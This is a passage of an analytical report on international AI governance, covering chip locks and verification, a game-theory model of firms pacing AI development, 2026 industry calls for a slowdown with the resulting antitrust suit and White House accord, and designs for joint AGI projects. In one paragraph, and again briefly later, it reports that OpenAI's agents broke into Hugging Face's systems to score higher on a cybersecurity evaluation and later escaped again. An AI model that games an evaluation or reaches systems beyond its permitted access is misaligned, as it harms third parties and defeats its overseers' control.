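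With verification alone, a cheat's head start lasts as long as the other side takes to detect the violation and respond. If detection takes 30 days and restarting a paused programme takes 60, the head start is 90 days, and the cheat keeps all its computers. If the cheat's chips need a new permission every week, the other side can stop sending permissions as soon as it detects the violation. The chips then stop within 37 days of when the cheating began. A lock that blocks forbidden training could prevent the head start if nobody defeats it.

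However, locks don't solve the problem of hidden chips. The MIRI drafters warn that owners could avoid new controls on existing chips by not installing the firmware, so governments would have to find the chips first. A cheat could also secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in advance or copy its models and algorithms before losing its data centres.

The time available could be much shorter than in this example. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI without much human help. Under Plan A, total computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. One that would have taken a year in 2030 could therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

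If the response window were also two weeks, Gan's payoffs would require about 0.8 findings a month, more than 14 times what the countries would pay for, so inspections alone could not deter cheating. A lock that requires weekly permission might also be too slow. It would be useful only if it prevented the forbidden task from starting, or if the rival could detect the violation and shut the chips down within days or even hours.

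The rival would also have to be willing to act, and Forethought worries most about this condition. If the US cheated, China could destroy American data centres, but the US could then destroy China's. Fear of retaliation, which discourages an attack under nuclear deterrence, would here discourage the punishment that is supposed to keep the agreement in place.

China would have a further reason to hesitate. Under Plan A, it would have a little more than half as much computing power as the US in 2040. If the two sides destroyed each other's data centres, they would fall back on chips stored since before the deal, and China would have only a tenth as much computing power as the US. To stop the loser from rebuilding quickly, they would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the robotic industry that AI had created. As in Gan's model, the threat fails if the country that has to carry it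 out would be better off waiting.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the punishment without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy most of both economies. The governments would also have to trust AI with the decision while they were still working out whether they could trust it.

Locks therefore give a cheat a smaller head start than a stricter agreement that relied on inspectors would, if the locks work and the rival is prepared to use them. If they fail, the outcome could be worse, because confidence in the locks would have let both countries accumulate much more computing power. Limiting the number of chips helps whether or not the locks work. The MIRI drafters estimate that if governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what superintelligence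 requires. They don't recommend going that far, because it would also end the safe use of existing AI.

A less drastic option from Forethought is to stop expanding computing power and let software improve slowly. Software is more likely to leak to covert projects, and the resulting AI systems may be harder to understand than larger ones that reason in plain language. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer overall, but leans toward starting with software because governments could still add chips later. If they first built huge data centres and then found the locks unreliable, they would have to persuade the owners to give up the data centres.

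## How AI companies' incentives help or block agreements

A government that promises to pause AI development is promising that its companies will stop. Those companies train the most advanced models, employ most of the people who understand them, and usually learn of dangerous results before officials do. They also lobby over laws that would let the government stop them. The US can therefore promise China only the restraint that it can force on American companies or that they would accept anyway.

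A company's interests also differ from its government's. It competes with firms in its own country as well as abroad, and its investors may care more about next year's revenue than about the balance of power. Nvidia, which sells chips to many of the competitors, earns money from a race whoever wins it. Models of races between states leave all this out. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow AI research to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

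### Two firms and a safety threshold

At each moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is the total of its past progress, so a lead of 0.5 means six months of full-speed work. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The yearly rate of disaster, called the hazard, can be constant or rise with the firm's distance above the threshold.

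A firm's profit at any moment is

e^(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ)

where *A*ᵢ is its own capability and *A*ⱼ is its rival's. Developing at full speed makes its own profit grow at a rate of α a year and its rival's shrink at a rate of β, with α larger than β. Firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Suppose α is 0.30, β is 0.20, *r* is 0.15 and *g* is 0.5. (These numbers only illustrate the formulas.) If both firms race at full speed, their profits grow by 10 percent a year until a disaster happens. If both pace themselves by moving at half speed, level with the safety threshold, profits grow by 5 percent a year and there is no risk. With a constant hazard λ, and with both firms starting at the threshold, the two policies are worth the following multiples of a firm's current yearly profit:

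Pacing: 1 / [*r* − *g*(α − β)]

Racing: 1 / [*r* − (α − β) + λ]

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 5 percent a year here. At a hazard of 10 percent, pacing is worth 10 years of current profit and racing is worth 6.7.

This comparison shows which outcome the firms prefer, but they may not reach it. Slowing to half speed lowers a firm's yearly growth by 5 percentage points if its rival does the same, but by 15 if it slows alone, because the rival's progress keeps cutting into its profit. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α, or 15 percent.

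Below 5 percent, racing is an equilibrium but permanent joint pacing is not. Between 5 and 15 percent, both are equilibria, as in a trust game. Above 15 percent, only joint pacing is an equilibrium, because a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival never did. Only a leader can reduce the risk by slowing down, since the hazard depends on the more capable firm.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs:

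| Speed of safety progress, *g* | Pacing is an equilibrium from | Racing is an equilibrium up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 2% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 3% |

At a hazard of 4 percent, the firms would race if *g* were 0.5, could race or pace if it were 0.8, and would pace if it were 0.9. Fudenberg and Koh treat *g* as fixed, but firms can pay for safety research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi thinks the companies spend so little on it that spending more would be in each one's own interest. If that's right, *g* could rise without any agreement. But published safety research also helps competitors, so each company has some reason to leave the work to others.

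The discount rate doesn't affect these cutoffs when the hazard is constant, but it does when the hazard starts at zero and grows as the firms move further above the threshold. In the example, pacing then becomes possible once each year of joint racing adds about 0.7 percentage points to the hazard, and racing remains an equilibrium up to about 4.4 points. If investors were more impatient and *r* were 0.25, pacing would become possible only at 1.2 points.

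Companies in a booming market have much more to lose by slowing down. If joint racing doubled profits every year, companies would pace only if the hazard reached about 35 percent. The discount rate would also have to exceed 69 percent, because otherwise the model assigns infinite value to racing forever without a disaster. The model therefore suits a maturing industry better than one growing at its fastest. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and they would pace at a lower hazard if they also cared about harm to everyone else.

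### When one firm is ahead

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader decides whether to wait. Suppose the leader is at the safety threshold, six months ahead of its rival, and the hazard above the threshold is 10 percent. If the leader slows to half speed, its rival catches up after a year.

| What happens | Value to the leader, in years of current profit |
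|---|---|
| The leader slows down, and both firms pace once they are level | 9.1 |
| The leader races from the start | 6.7 |
| The leader slows down, but both firms race once they are level | 6.4 |

The leader should slow down only if it expects the rival to pace itself after catching up. Even then, the leader would wait only for a rival up to about 2.7 years behind at a hazard of 10 percent, or less than about six months behind at 6 percent.

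Firms can also wait too long to start pacing. If they are level but already above the threshold, they have to stop completely until safety research catches up, and their existing models remain dangerous in the meantime. They will stop for up to about 3.2 years if the hazard is 10 percent, but only about 11 months if it is 6 percent. If safety research needs longer than that to catch up, they keep racing, even though they would have preferred to pace if they had started at the threshold.

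### What rivals cannot see

AI companies often use a model internally for some time before they release it, so a competitor may not know how capable their latest model is. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can race for *L* years before its rival finds out. With a lag of one year and *g* at 0.5, it gains a six-month lead that its rival can't close by racing.

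In the example, at a hazard of 5.5 percent, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is about six months or less. At 6 percent the limit is a year, and at 10 percent it is nearly six years. At 15 percent or more, pacing is an equilibrium however long the lag is. But whenever there is a lag, joint racing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk, partly because Fudenberg and Koh use a less demanding definition of equilibrium here.

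The remedy is to let outsiders see internal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing evaluators inside a company to follow its research. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could do this. At a hazard of 6 percent, cutting the lag from 18 months to six would make pacing possible. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness can make a close race more dangerous, but in their model competitors choose a level of safety once and can't respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness helps because a firm can respond quickly when its rival speeds up.

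The model also assumes that a capability creates no risk until a company deploys it, but an incident in July 2026 suggests otherwise. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training. If internal models can cause a disaster, a hidden programme can endanger the rival without warning, as well as overtake it.

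### The calls to slow down

Later that month, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They didn't ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to have ready if a slowdown became necessary.

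The signatories acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This is consistent with a hazard between 5 and 15 percent in the example, where each firm would slow down if the other did. But they could also have said it if they expected nothing to come of the statement, since signing it didn't oblige their employers to do anything.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further and proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would give embedded evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whether or not its competitors did. By November it had begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier,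 Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

Based on their model, Fudenberg and Koh recommend embedded evaluators, but these shorten the lag only if competitors learn what the evaluators find. An evaluator who privately confirms that Anthropic follows its safety rules doesn't tell OpenAI how fast Anthropic is moving.

Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He says today's models are far more useful to study, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the model's terms, *g* depends partly on how capable AI already is, so slowing down too early would waste time and slowing down too late would leave safety research too far behind.

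If Finke is right that US models are about seven months ahead, American companies could not delay their progress by a year or two on their own without losing their lead. If they worked at half speed while Chinese companies worked at full speed, the Chinese companies would catch up after 14 months. The American companies would have done seven months' work by then, a delay of only seven months. Amodei also wants to keep US export controls on chips. If these slowed Chinese companies to three-quarters speed, the American lead would last 28 months and the delay would be 14 months. Both estimates assume that Chinese companies learn nothing extra from American ones. A longer delay would need China's agreement.

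### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

On the day Amodei published the September essay, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably in public. Six days later, on 18 September, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued the companies. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow their progress and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cite the July statement as evidence that the coordination began earlier.

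Felstead (2026) had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic was already discussing. Amodei acknowledged the problem in his essay and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work on safety.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. In the example, however, a firm slows down against a racing rival only if the hazard exceeds 15 percent. Between 5 and 15 percent, it slows down only if it expects the rival to do the same. US antitrust law targets agreements between competitors and generally doesn't punish companies that match each other's conduct independently, so two firms that were already pacing might be safe. Racing firms take a legal risk if they try to arrange to slow down together. A waiver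 could therefore make a large difference when the hazard is between 5 and 15 percent. At 10 percent, for example, moving from racing to pacing raises each firm's value from 6.7 to 10 years of profit. A waiver would do nothing at a hazard of 3 percent, because each firm would still prefer to race.

The model also gives some support to the plaintiffs' distrust of private deals. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some conditions, two firms can earn more by taking turns developing above the safety threshold than by pacing. The example meets those conditions at a hazard of 10 percent, so the firms' most profitable agreement would not be the safe one. A waiver that let companies agree on anything could protect such a deal. It would be harder to misuse if it covered only limits on development and a regulator attended the talks.

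### A voluntary accord and a leaked bill

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September, but on the 29th the White House published an Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed it. They promised four layers of protection: controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the promises are voluntary but "morally binding", and that federal legislation could follow.

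In early December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. These deadlines make the accord easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has named an auditor. It will be harder to tell how much the auditor may inspect or what happens after a bad report.

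The accord doesn't slow anyone down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits might reduce the hazard at a given speed, but in the model a lower hazard also makes racing more attractive. If audits cut the hazard from 6 to 4 percent in the example, joint pacing would stop being an equilibrium, and companies would race for longer, though more safely each year. Audits support a slowdown only if they also speed up safety research or let competitors see each other's progress.

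Companies also try to shape the laws that might replace such promises. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei had argued for mandatory testing and a federal power to block dangerous models. In October, Politico published a confidential bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

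Because of its court test, the leaked bill would give the US the power to deal with emergencies but not to keep a treaty. A hazard of 10 percent a year is high enough for both firms in the example to prefer pacing, but a judge might not call it imminent. A government that had promised China a pause would also need to stop training runs because of that promise, without proving that each one was about to cause a catastrophe.

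In November, Amodei proposed stronger principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Anthropic may have written the October bill to match what it thought Congress would pass, or it may lobby privately for weaker rules than it supports publicly. A revised bill that included the speed limits would support the first explanation.

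### Willing to slow down, or protecting a lead?

This may mean that the companies would really slow down if the others did, or that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) makes a similar point about Anthropic's June call for a slowdown, which came days after the company had reportedly filed for a share sale at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

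The timing is weak evidence. A company about to sell shares might want to look responsible, but telling investors that its main product should improve more slowly could also lower its share price. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* gives a more specific reason for suspicion. It argues that the safety rules Amodei wants would shut out open-source models, which anyone can download and run, and so remove a source of cheap competition. Expensive tests could have this effect whatever their purpose, because a large company can afford them more easily than a small one.

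A leader's preference about who keeps the lead during a slowdown reveals more about its motives. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader lets its rival catch up. Amodei instead says coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Suppose a law held both firms to half speed, so that a six-month lead never closed, and each firm got the equivalent of 10 years of its current profit. If the law slowed only the leader until the follower caught up, the leader would get 9.1 years' worth and the follower 11.5. A leader that wanted protection from its rival would prefer the first law. A leader that mainly feared a disaster should accept either, because at a hazard of 10 percent both would give it far more than the 6.7 years' worth it would get from racing.

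The same numbers make Altman's and Musk's support less impressive. A company that is behind gains from any slowdown that binds the leader first, so it can support one without caring much about safety. Its support would be better evidence that it cares about safety if it also accepted limits that took effect before it had caught up.

Companies could provide better evidence by giving something up. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face breach, and Fortune reported a second pause in September after OpenAI's agents escaped again. But a company would want to fix such security failures even if it had no interest in a wider slowdown. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. Auditors could test such claims by checking whether a company held back a finished model, for how long, and what its competitors did in the meantime.

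A company that would slow down if others did could also publicly promise to stay below a stated speed as long as named competitors did the same and evaluators confirmed it. The promise would barely restrict the company if nobody else joined, so refusing to make it, even with an antitrust waiver, would suggest that the company preferred to race. For a government planning a long agreement, the most useful evidence might come when the companies' ranking changes. If Anthropic lost its lead and still supported limits that kept it in second place, a wish to protect its lead could no longer explain its support.

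## Joint AI projects and the division of control and benefits

A limit on AI development lets each country keep its own programme but restricts how far that programme may go. A country that gives up its programme for a joint project gets something in return, such as a share of the profits, use of the technology and a say in what the project builds. Its staff can also observe the work directly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that a joint project would have to tell its members when a large training run was about to start, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use. Members could pass some of this information to rivals outside the project.

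The leading state or company gives up the most in a joint project. It has to show others research that they could copy, share income that it might have kept, and perhaps get permission before it releases a model. A single project also removes the competition that limits any one developer's power. Unless its members also ban or absorb competing projects, though, a joint laboratory only adds another competitor.

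### Five designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest version, in which the consortium described earlier would train all models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would make cloud companies block training runs above that limit everywhere else, and would withhold AI chips and chip-making equipment from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The US and China might start the consortium, but any country could join. Members would first share scientific results such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to pass on, and later the income from general-purpose systems. Only vetted researchers would enter the laboratory, which might be in a neutral country such as Singapore. The proposal contains no voting rule and leaves aside whether governments would agree to it. *Taking control* (2023) takes up the same design and relies on a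 global cap on computing power to keep the consortium out of a race.

Many people instead talk of a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose members pooled their money because none could afford large particle accelerators alone. The name covers several ideas, from a safety laboratory to a full programme to build AGI. Belfield agrees that the rising cost of AI is a reason to pool money, but thinks CERN is a poor comparison on security because its physics has few military uses. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, adds that an international staff would make espionage hard to prevent. The great powers might find such a project more agreeable than an American one, but it wouldn't stop them from running their own.

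Belfield prefers a partnership between the US, its democratic allies and Western companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. The US leads that programme, and allies fall into three tiers that reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how soon. In the AI partnership, the US would make the decisions after informing or consulting the others, who could object or leave. Members would use the models remotely or license copies for use at home. The partners would begin with one pilot project and decide on each larger data centre separately. China would stay outside, though the partners might show it some of their safety tests or even admit inspectors. Belfield ranks this design above a private or a purely national project on legitimacy, safety and three other criteria, but last on feasibility.

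In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), Will MacAskill describes an "Intelsat for AGI" that would give allies formal votes. Its nine founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The US would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that don't train forbidden models or attack members. Other countries and large companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies would get no votes. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the idea is to let other countries influence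 only a few important decisions and leave daily management to the US. The work is unfinished, and Forethought doesn't plan to continue it.

Bostrom would leave AGI to one or more companies and let people and governments worldwide buy shares, with a possible limit of 20 percent for any one country. The host government, most likely the US, would still regulate the company but promise not to seize it. Owning shares might not bring much control. Bostrom's illustration has shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. If 1 percent of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the holders of that 1 percent would have 91 percent of the votes. A country whose one-vote shares made up 20 percent of the total would have less than 2 percent of the votes.

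| Design | Who joins | Who decides | Who profits | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Any state | Not specified | All member states | No large training runs or advanced chips |
| CERN for AI | Allies, or all states | Varies | Varies | They can run rival projects |
| Allied partnership | The US, its allies and companies | The US, after consultation | Members and companies, the US most | Little access to chips, some reassurance |
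| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then others | Member states, by equity | Investors and countries in good standing | Benefits if they comply, no AI trade if they don't |
| Open global investment | Anyone who can buy shares | Shareholders, within the host's laws | Shareholders | They can invest, but may face export controls |

### What a vote is worth

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose four members hold 52, 20, 15 and 13 percent. If a simple majority is enough, the largest member decides everything alone. If decisions need 67 percent, it must win over the member with 20 or the member with 15. Adding the smallest member's votes brings it only to 65, and the other three together have only 48. The smallest member's vote therefore never changes the outcome, although its share is only two percentage points below the next member's.

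The Shapley–Shubik index measures each member's power by supposing that members join a coalition one at a time. A member's share of power is the fraction of all possible orders in which it is decisive, meaning that its votes bring the coalition to the quota. The smallest member is never decisive, so only the six possible orders of the other three matter. The largest member is decisive in the four orders in which it comes second or third. In the other two, it comes first and the next member is decisive. The shares of power are therefore 4/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 0. If the quota were 65, the smallest member would have as much power as each of the two middle ones, and the shares would be 9/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12.

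MacAskill's draft also gives the largest member 52 percent, so the US would win any ordinary vote. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what values to train into it, need two thirds, but the draft doesn't make clear what the two thirds is a fraction of. If it means two thirds of all equity, the US and the other founders would only just reach it together, with 67 percent. Before anyone else bought shares, each of the eight other founders could block a major decision if they held equal amounts. If it means two thirds of the equity that carries votes, the US would start with 52 of the founders' 67 points, or 78 percent of the votes, and could decide alone. Even if the 10 percent reserved for countries in good standing also carried votes, the US would have 67.5 percent, just over two thirds.

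A second rule, which is in the main proposal but not in the draft treaty attached to it, would protect the allies under either reading. It requires at least two thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision as well, so the US would need the support of five of the other eight. Under the reading that lets the US reach two thirds alone, this rule would cut its share of power on the Shapley–Shubik index from 100 to 44 percent and give each ally about 7 percent. The index assumes that founders are equally likely to join a coalition in any order, so it overstates the allies' power if some of them usually side with the US. If all four of its Five Eyes partners always sided with it, the US would need only one of the chip-supply countries. Putting the founders' rule into the treaty would still change the allies' position more than a few extra percentage points of equity would.

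### Why the United States shared control of Intelsat

The original Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the US chose to share the network, although it was far ahead in the technology and could have built one alone. Allies had put no real pressure on it to share.

Building a satellite network alone was technically easy for the US but would have achieved much less of what it wanted. The US was trying to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and imposing a network on them would have been poor propaganda. It also expected that if it did nothing, the telephone company AT&T would build a system mainly for rich countries. In addition, it needed foreign governments to allow ground stations on their territory, and it needed radio frequencies from an international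 body in which every country had one vote. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but found that they lacked the technology and negotiated for the best terms they could get.

The first agreement, in 1964, gave members votes according to how much they were expected to use the network, based on their international telephone traffic. The US also counted long-distance domestic calls, including those to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico, and started with 60.1 percent of the votes. Its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. However, 14 kinds of important decision needed the US vote plus another 12.5 percent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so the US needed some European votes. After 60 days without agreement, the extra share needed for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, fell to 8.5 percent.

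The delay made a large difference if the Europeans voted as one bloc and the other three allies as another. During the first 60 days, the US and Europe each had half the power and the other three allies had none. Afterwards, the US could get the votes it needed from either group, as the largest member can in the earlier example, and Europe's share of the power dropped to 1/6. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

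The US got these terms by promising to negotiate new ones later, when everyone expected its technological lead to be smaller and Europe's bargaining position to be stronger. It accepted less influence later in return for a quick agreement and control over the early choices, such as the type of satellite. The renegotiated agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the US vote at 40 percent however much the US used the network, took management away from the American company COMSAT, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems.

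MacAskill's draft copies this arrangement. Members would negotiate permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Europe could wait in the 1960s because satellites were becoming easier to build, but if AGI put the US further ahead, US allies would be renegotiating when they had the least to offer. The draft tries to prevent this with shutdown switches that every founder's leaders could use, and by dividing the encrypted models among the founders. These safeguards would have to keep working against a much stronger US, the same commitment problem that weakens other promises by a dominant state. Forethought accepts that the US may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its lead to grow. The military value of AGI is another difficulty, since armed forces in the satellite era could set up separate classified systems.

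### Who gives something up first

In 1946, when the US was the only country with nuclear weapons, it considered sharing its nuclear technology. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the plan produced by a committee under Dean Acheson and a group of experts under David Lilienthal. The planners thought inspections would not be enough, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and carry out all the dangerous work itself, while countries kept their peaceful reactors. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that the planners also wanted the authority to lead the field technically, because an agency that only enforced rules might not recognise a new threat. The same argument applies to a joint AI laboratory.

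Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. The US would eliminate its bombs only once the authority could ensure that no other country was able to build one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban nuclear weapons first and discuss how to enforce the ban afterwards, as the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts.

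Each plan's order of steps put nearly all the early risk on one side. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its own project and admitted foreign inspectors while the US still had its bombs. Under Gromyko's, the US would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some, which it was, with the help of information its spies had taken from Los Alamos. American disarmament would have been easier to check because, according to Goldschmidt, a former head of the French Atomic Energy Commission, the US had only about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946, so it could not have hidden many.

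Smaller steps might have spread the risk. In November 1945 the American science adviser Vannevar Bush had proposed that countries first share basic research, then introduce inspections while gradually exchanging more sensitive information, and only then convert the bombs to peaceful uses. But the order of steps was probably not the only obstacle. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and that there were so many obstacles that failure was "overdetermined". Ten countries voted for the plan in December, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than three years later. Building its own bomb was such a good outside option that it had little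 reason to accept either a permanent American lead or a tie under international control.

A joint AI project raises the same question of which steps should come first. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the US and a few other countries could first stop large training runs at home and then build a treaty on that. These leading countries would take the early risk, since countries outside the group could catch up. In Belfield's proposal, the partners would build their project first and seek agreements with China last, so China would have to watch the project grow before it got any guarantees. As a middle course, China could gain a new right of inspection each time the project expanded and accept a new limit in return, so that neither side would have to stake everything on the first step. But AI may be harder to share than the bomb was. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons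 add little once a country can reliably retaliate, whereas nobody can see a similar point at which a country would have enough AI.

### Sharing discoveries to keep a follower out

A leader could also share technology without setting up a joint laboratory. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a deal in which the follower stops its own research. In return, the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower resumes its research, they return to racing permanently.

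The model distinguishes ordinary AI advances from transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. In the main example, each ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 in every later period. A country gets all of this if it alone has the discovery, and two countries that both have it get 0.45 each. Sharing a discovery therefore lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 a period. In return, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, which brings a payoff of 1 a period, while losing brings −4. The leader also avoids accidents from the follower's research, which would lower each country's payoff by an average of 0.25 a period. The follower gets a steady supply of tested technology without spending 1 a period on research.

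In this example the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the follower thinks its chance of winning is too good to give up. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries. If the penalty for losing the race is 1 instead of 4, the deal fails at every gap. The follower would accept it, but losing is no longer bad enough for the leader to share. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal possible, whereas in the RAND model a bigger difference between first and second place always makes racing more tempting.

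More generally, such a middle range of gaps exists if discoveries come quickly, each one has only a small chance of being transformative, and the stakes of the final breakthrough are high. The value of ordinary advances also has to be moderate. If it is low, a follower far enough behind drops out without a deal. If it is too high, both sides want to do their own research whatever the gap.

Sharing discoveries with a follower can avoid the commitment problem that makes it refuse payments to pause. A follower that is paid to pause falls further behind until it can no longer threaten to race, so it could not punish a leader that stopped paying. Sharing keeps the follower close enough to punish a leader that cheats. This advantage is greatest when ordinary progress is fast but transformative AI is far off. In some cases, only payments work.

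Stafford and Trager find that the deal can hold even when one side can't check on the other. In one version of the model, the follower can do research in secret. It may still choose not to if transformative AI is a long way off, or if accidents are likely or damaging, since an accident would reveal the research. In another version, the follower can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over discoveries one at a time on a fixed schedule. If bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to share, the follower can't tell this from cheating, and the deal collapses. They don't test a case in which neither side can see what the other is doing. A government that expects transformative AI soon has little reason to rely on the deal, because secret research is most tempting then.

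Their historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons refused to accept an early American and Soviet draft unless they got something in return, and the final text promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, though alliances and other influences also played a part. But Summerscales writes that France, India and Pakistan all received peaceful nuclear assistance and later built weapons. It may be even harder to share AI without helping a rival's dangerous work, because the same improvement in training methods could improve both medical and military models. The follower's ability to rejoin the race gives the leader a reason to keep its promises, but each shared discovery also improves the technology the follower would have if it did rejoin.

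### What each side could get without a joint project

The US has the best outside option, so it would most easily accept the designs that require the fewest concessions from it. Belfield's partnership leaves the US in charge, and Bostrom's proposal mainly requires it not to seize the company. The consortium would require it to close its leading companies' frontier work. MacAskill thinks the US might join an Intelsat for AGI to share costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its chip supply. He thinks it might also join if other countries threatened to withhold chips, close their markets or even attack.

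MacAskill also expects the US to be more willing if its leaders believe AI could soon improve itself very rapidly, because they would then take other countries' threats more seriously and accept larger sacrifices. But the same belief could make going alone look more valuable. In the earlier bargaining example, no deal was possible once the stronger side expected to get more than 65 out of 100 by itself. Evidence of rapid progress would therefore favour a joint project only if it also persuaded the US that a solo project might go badly wrong or provoke an attack.

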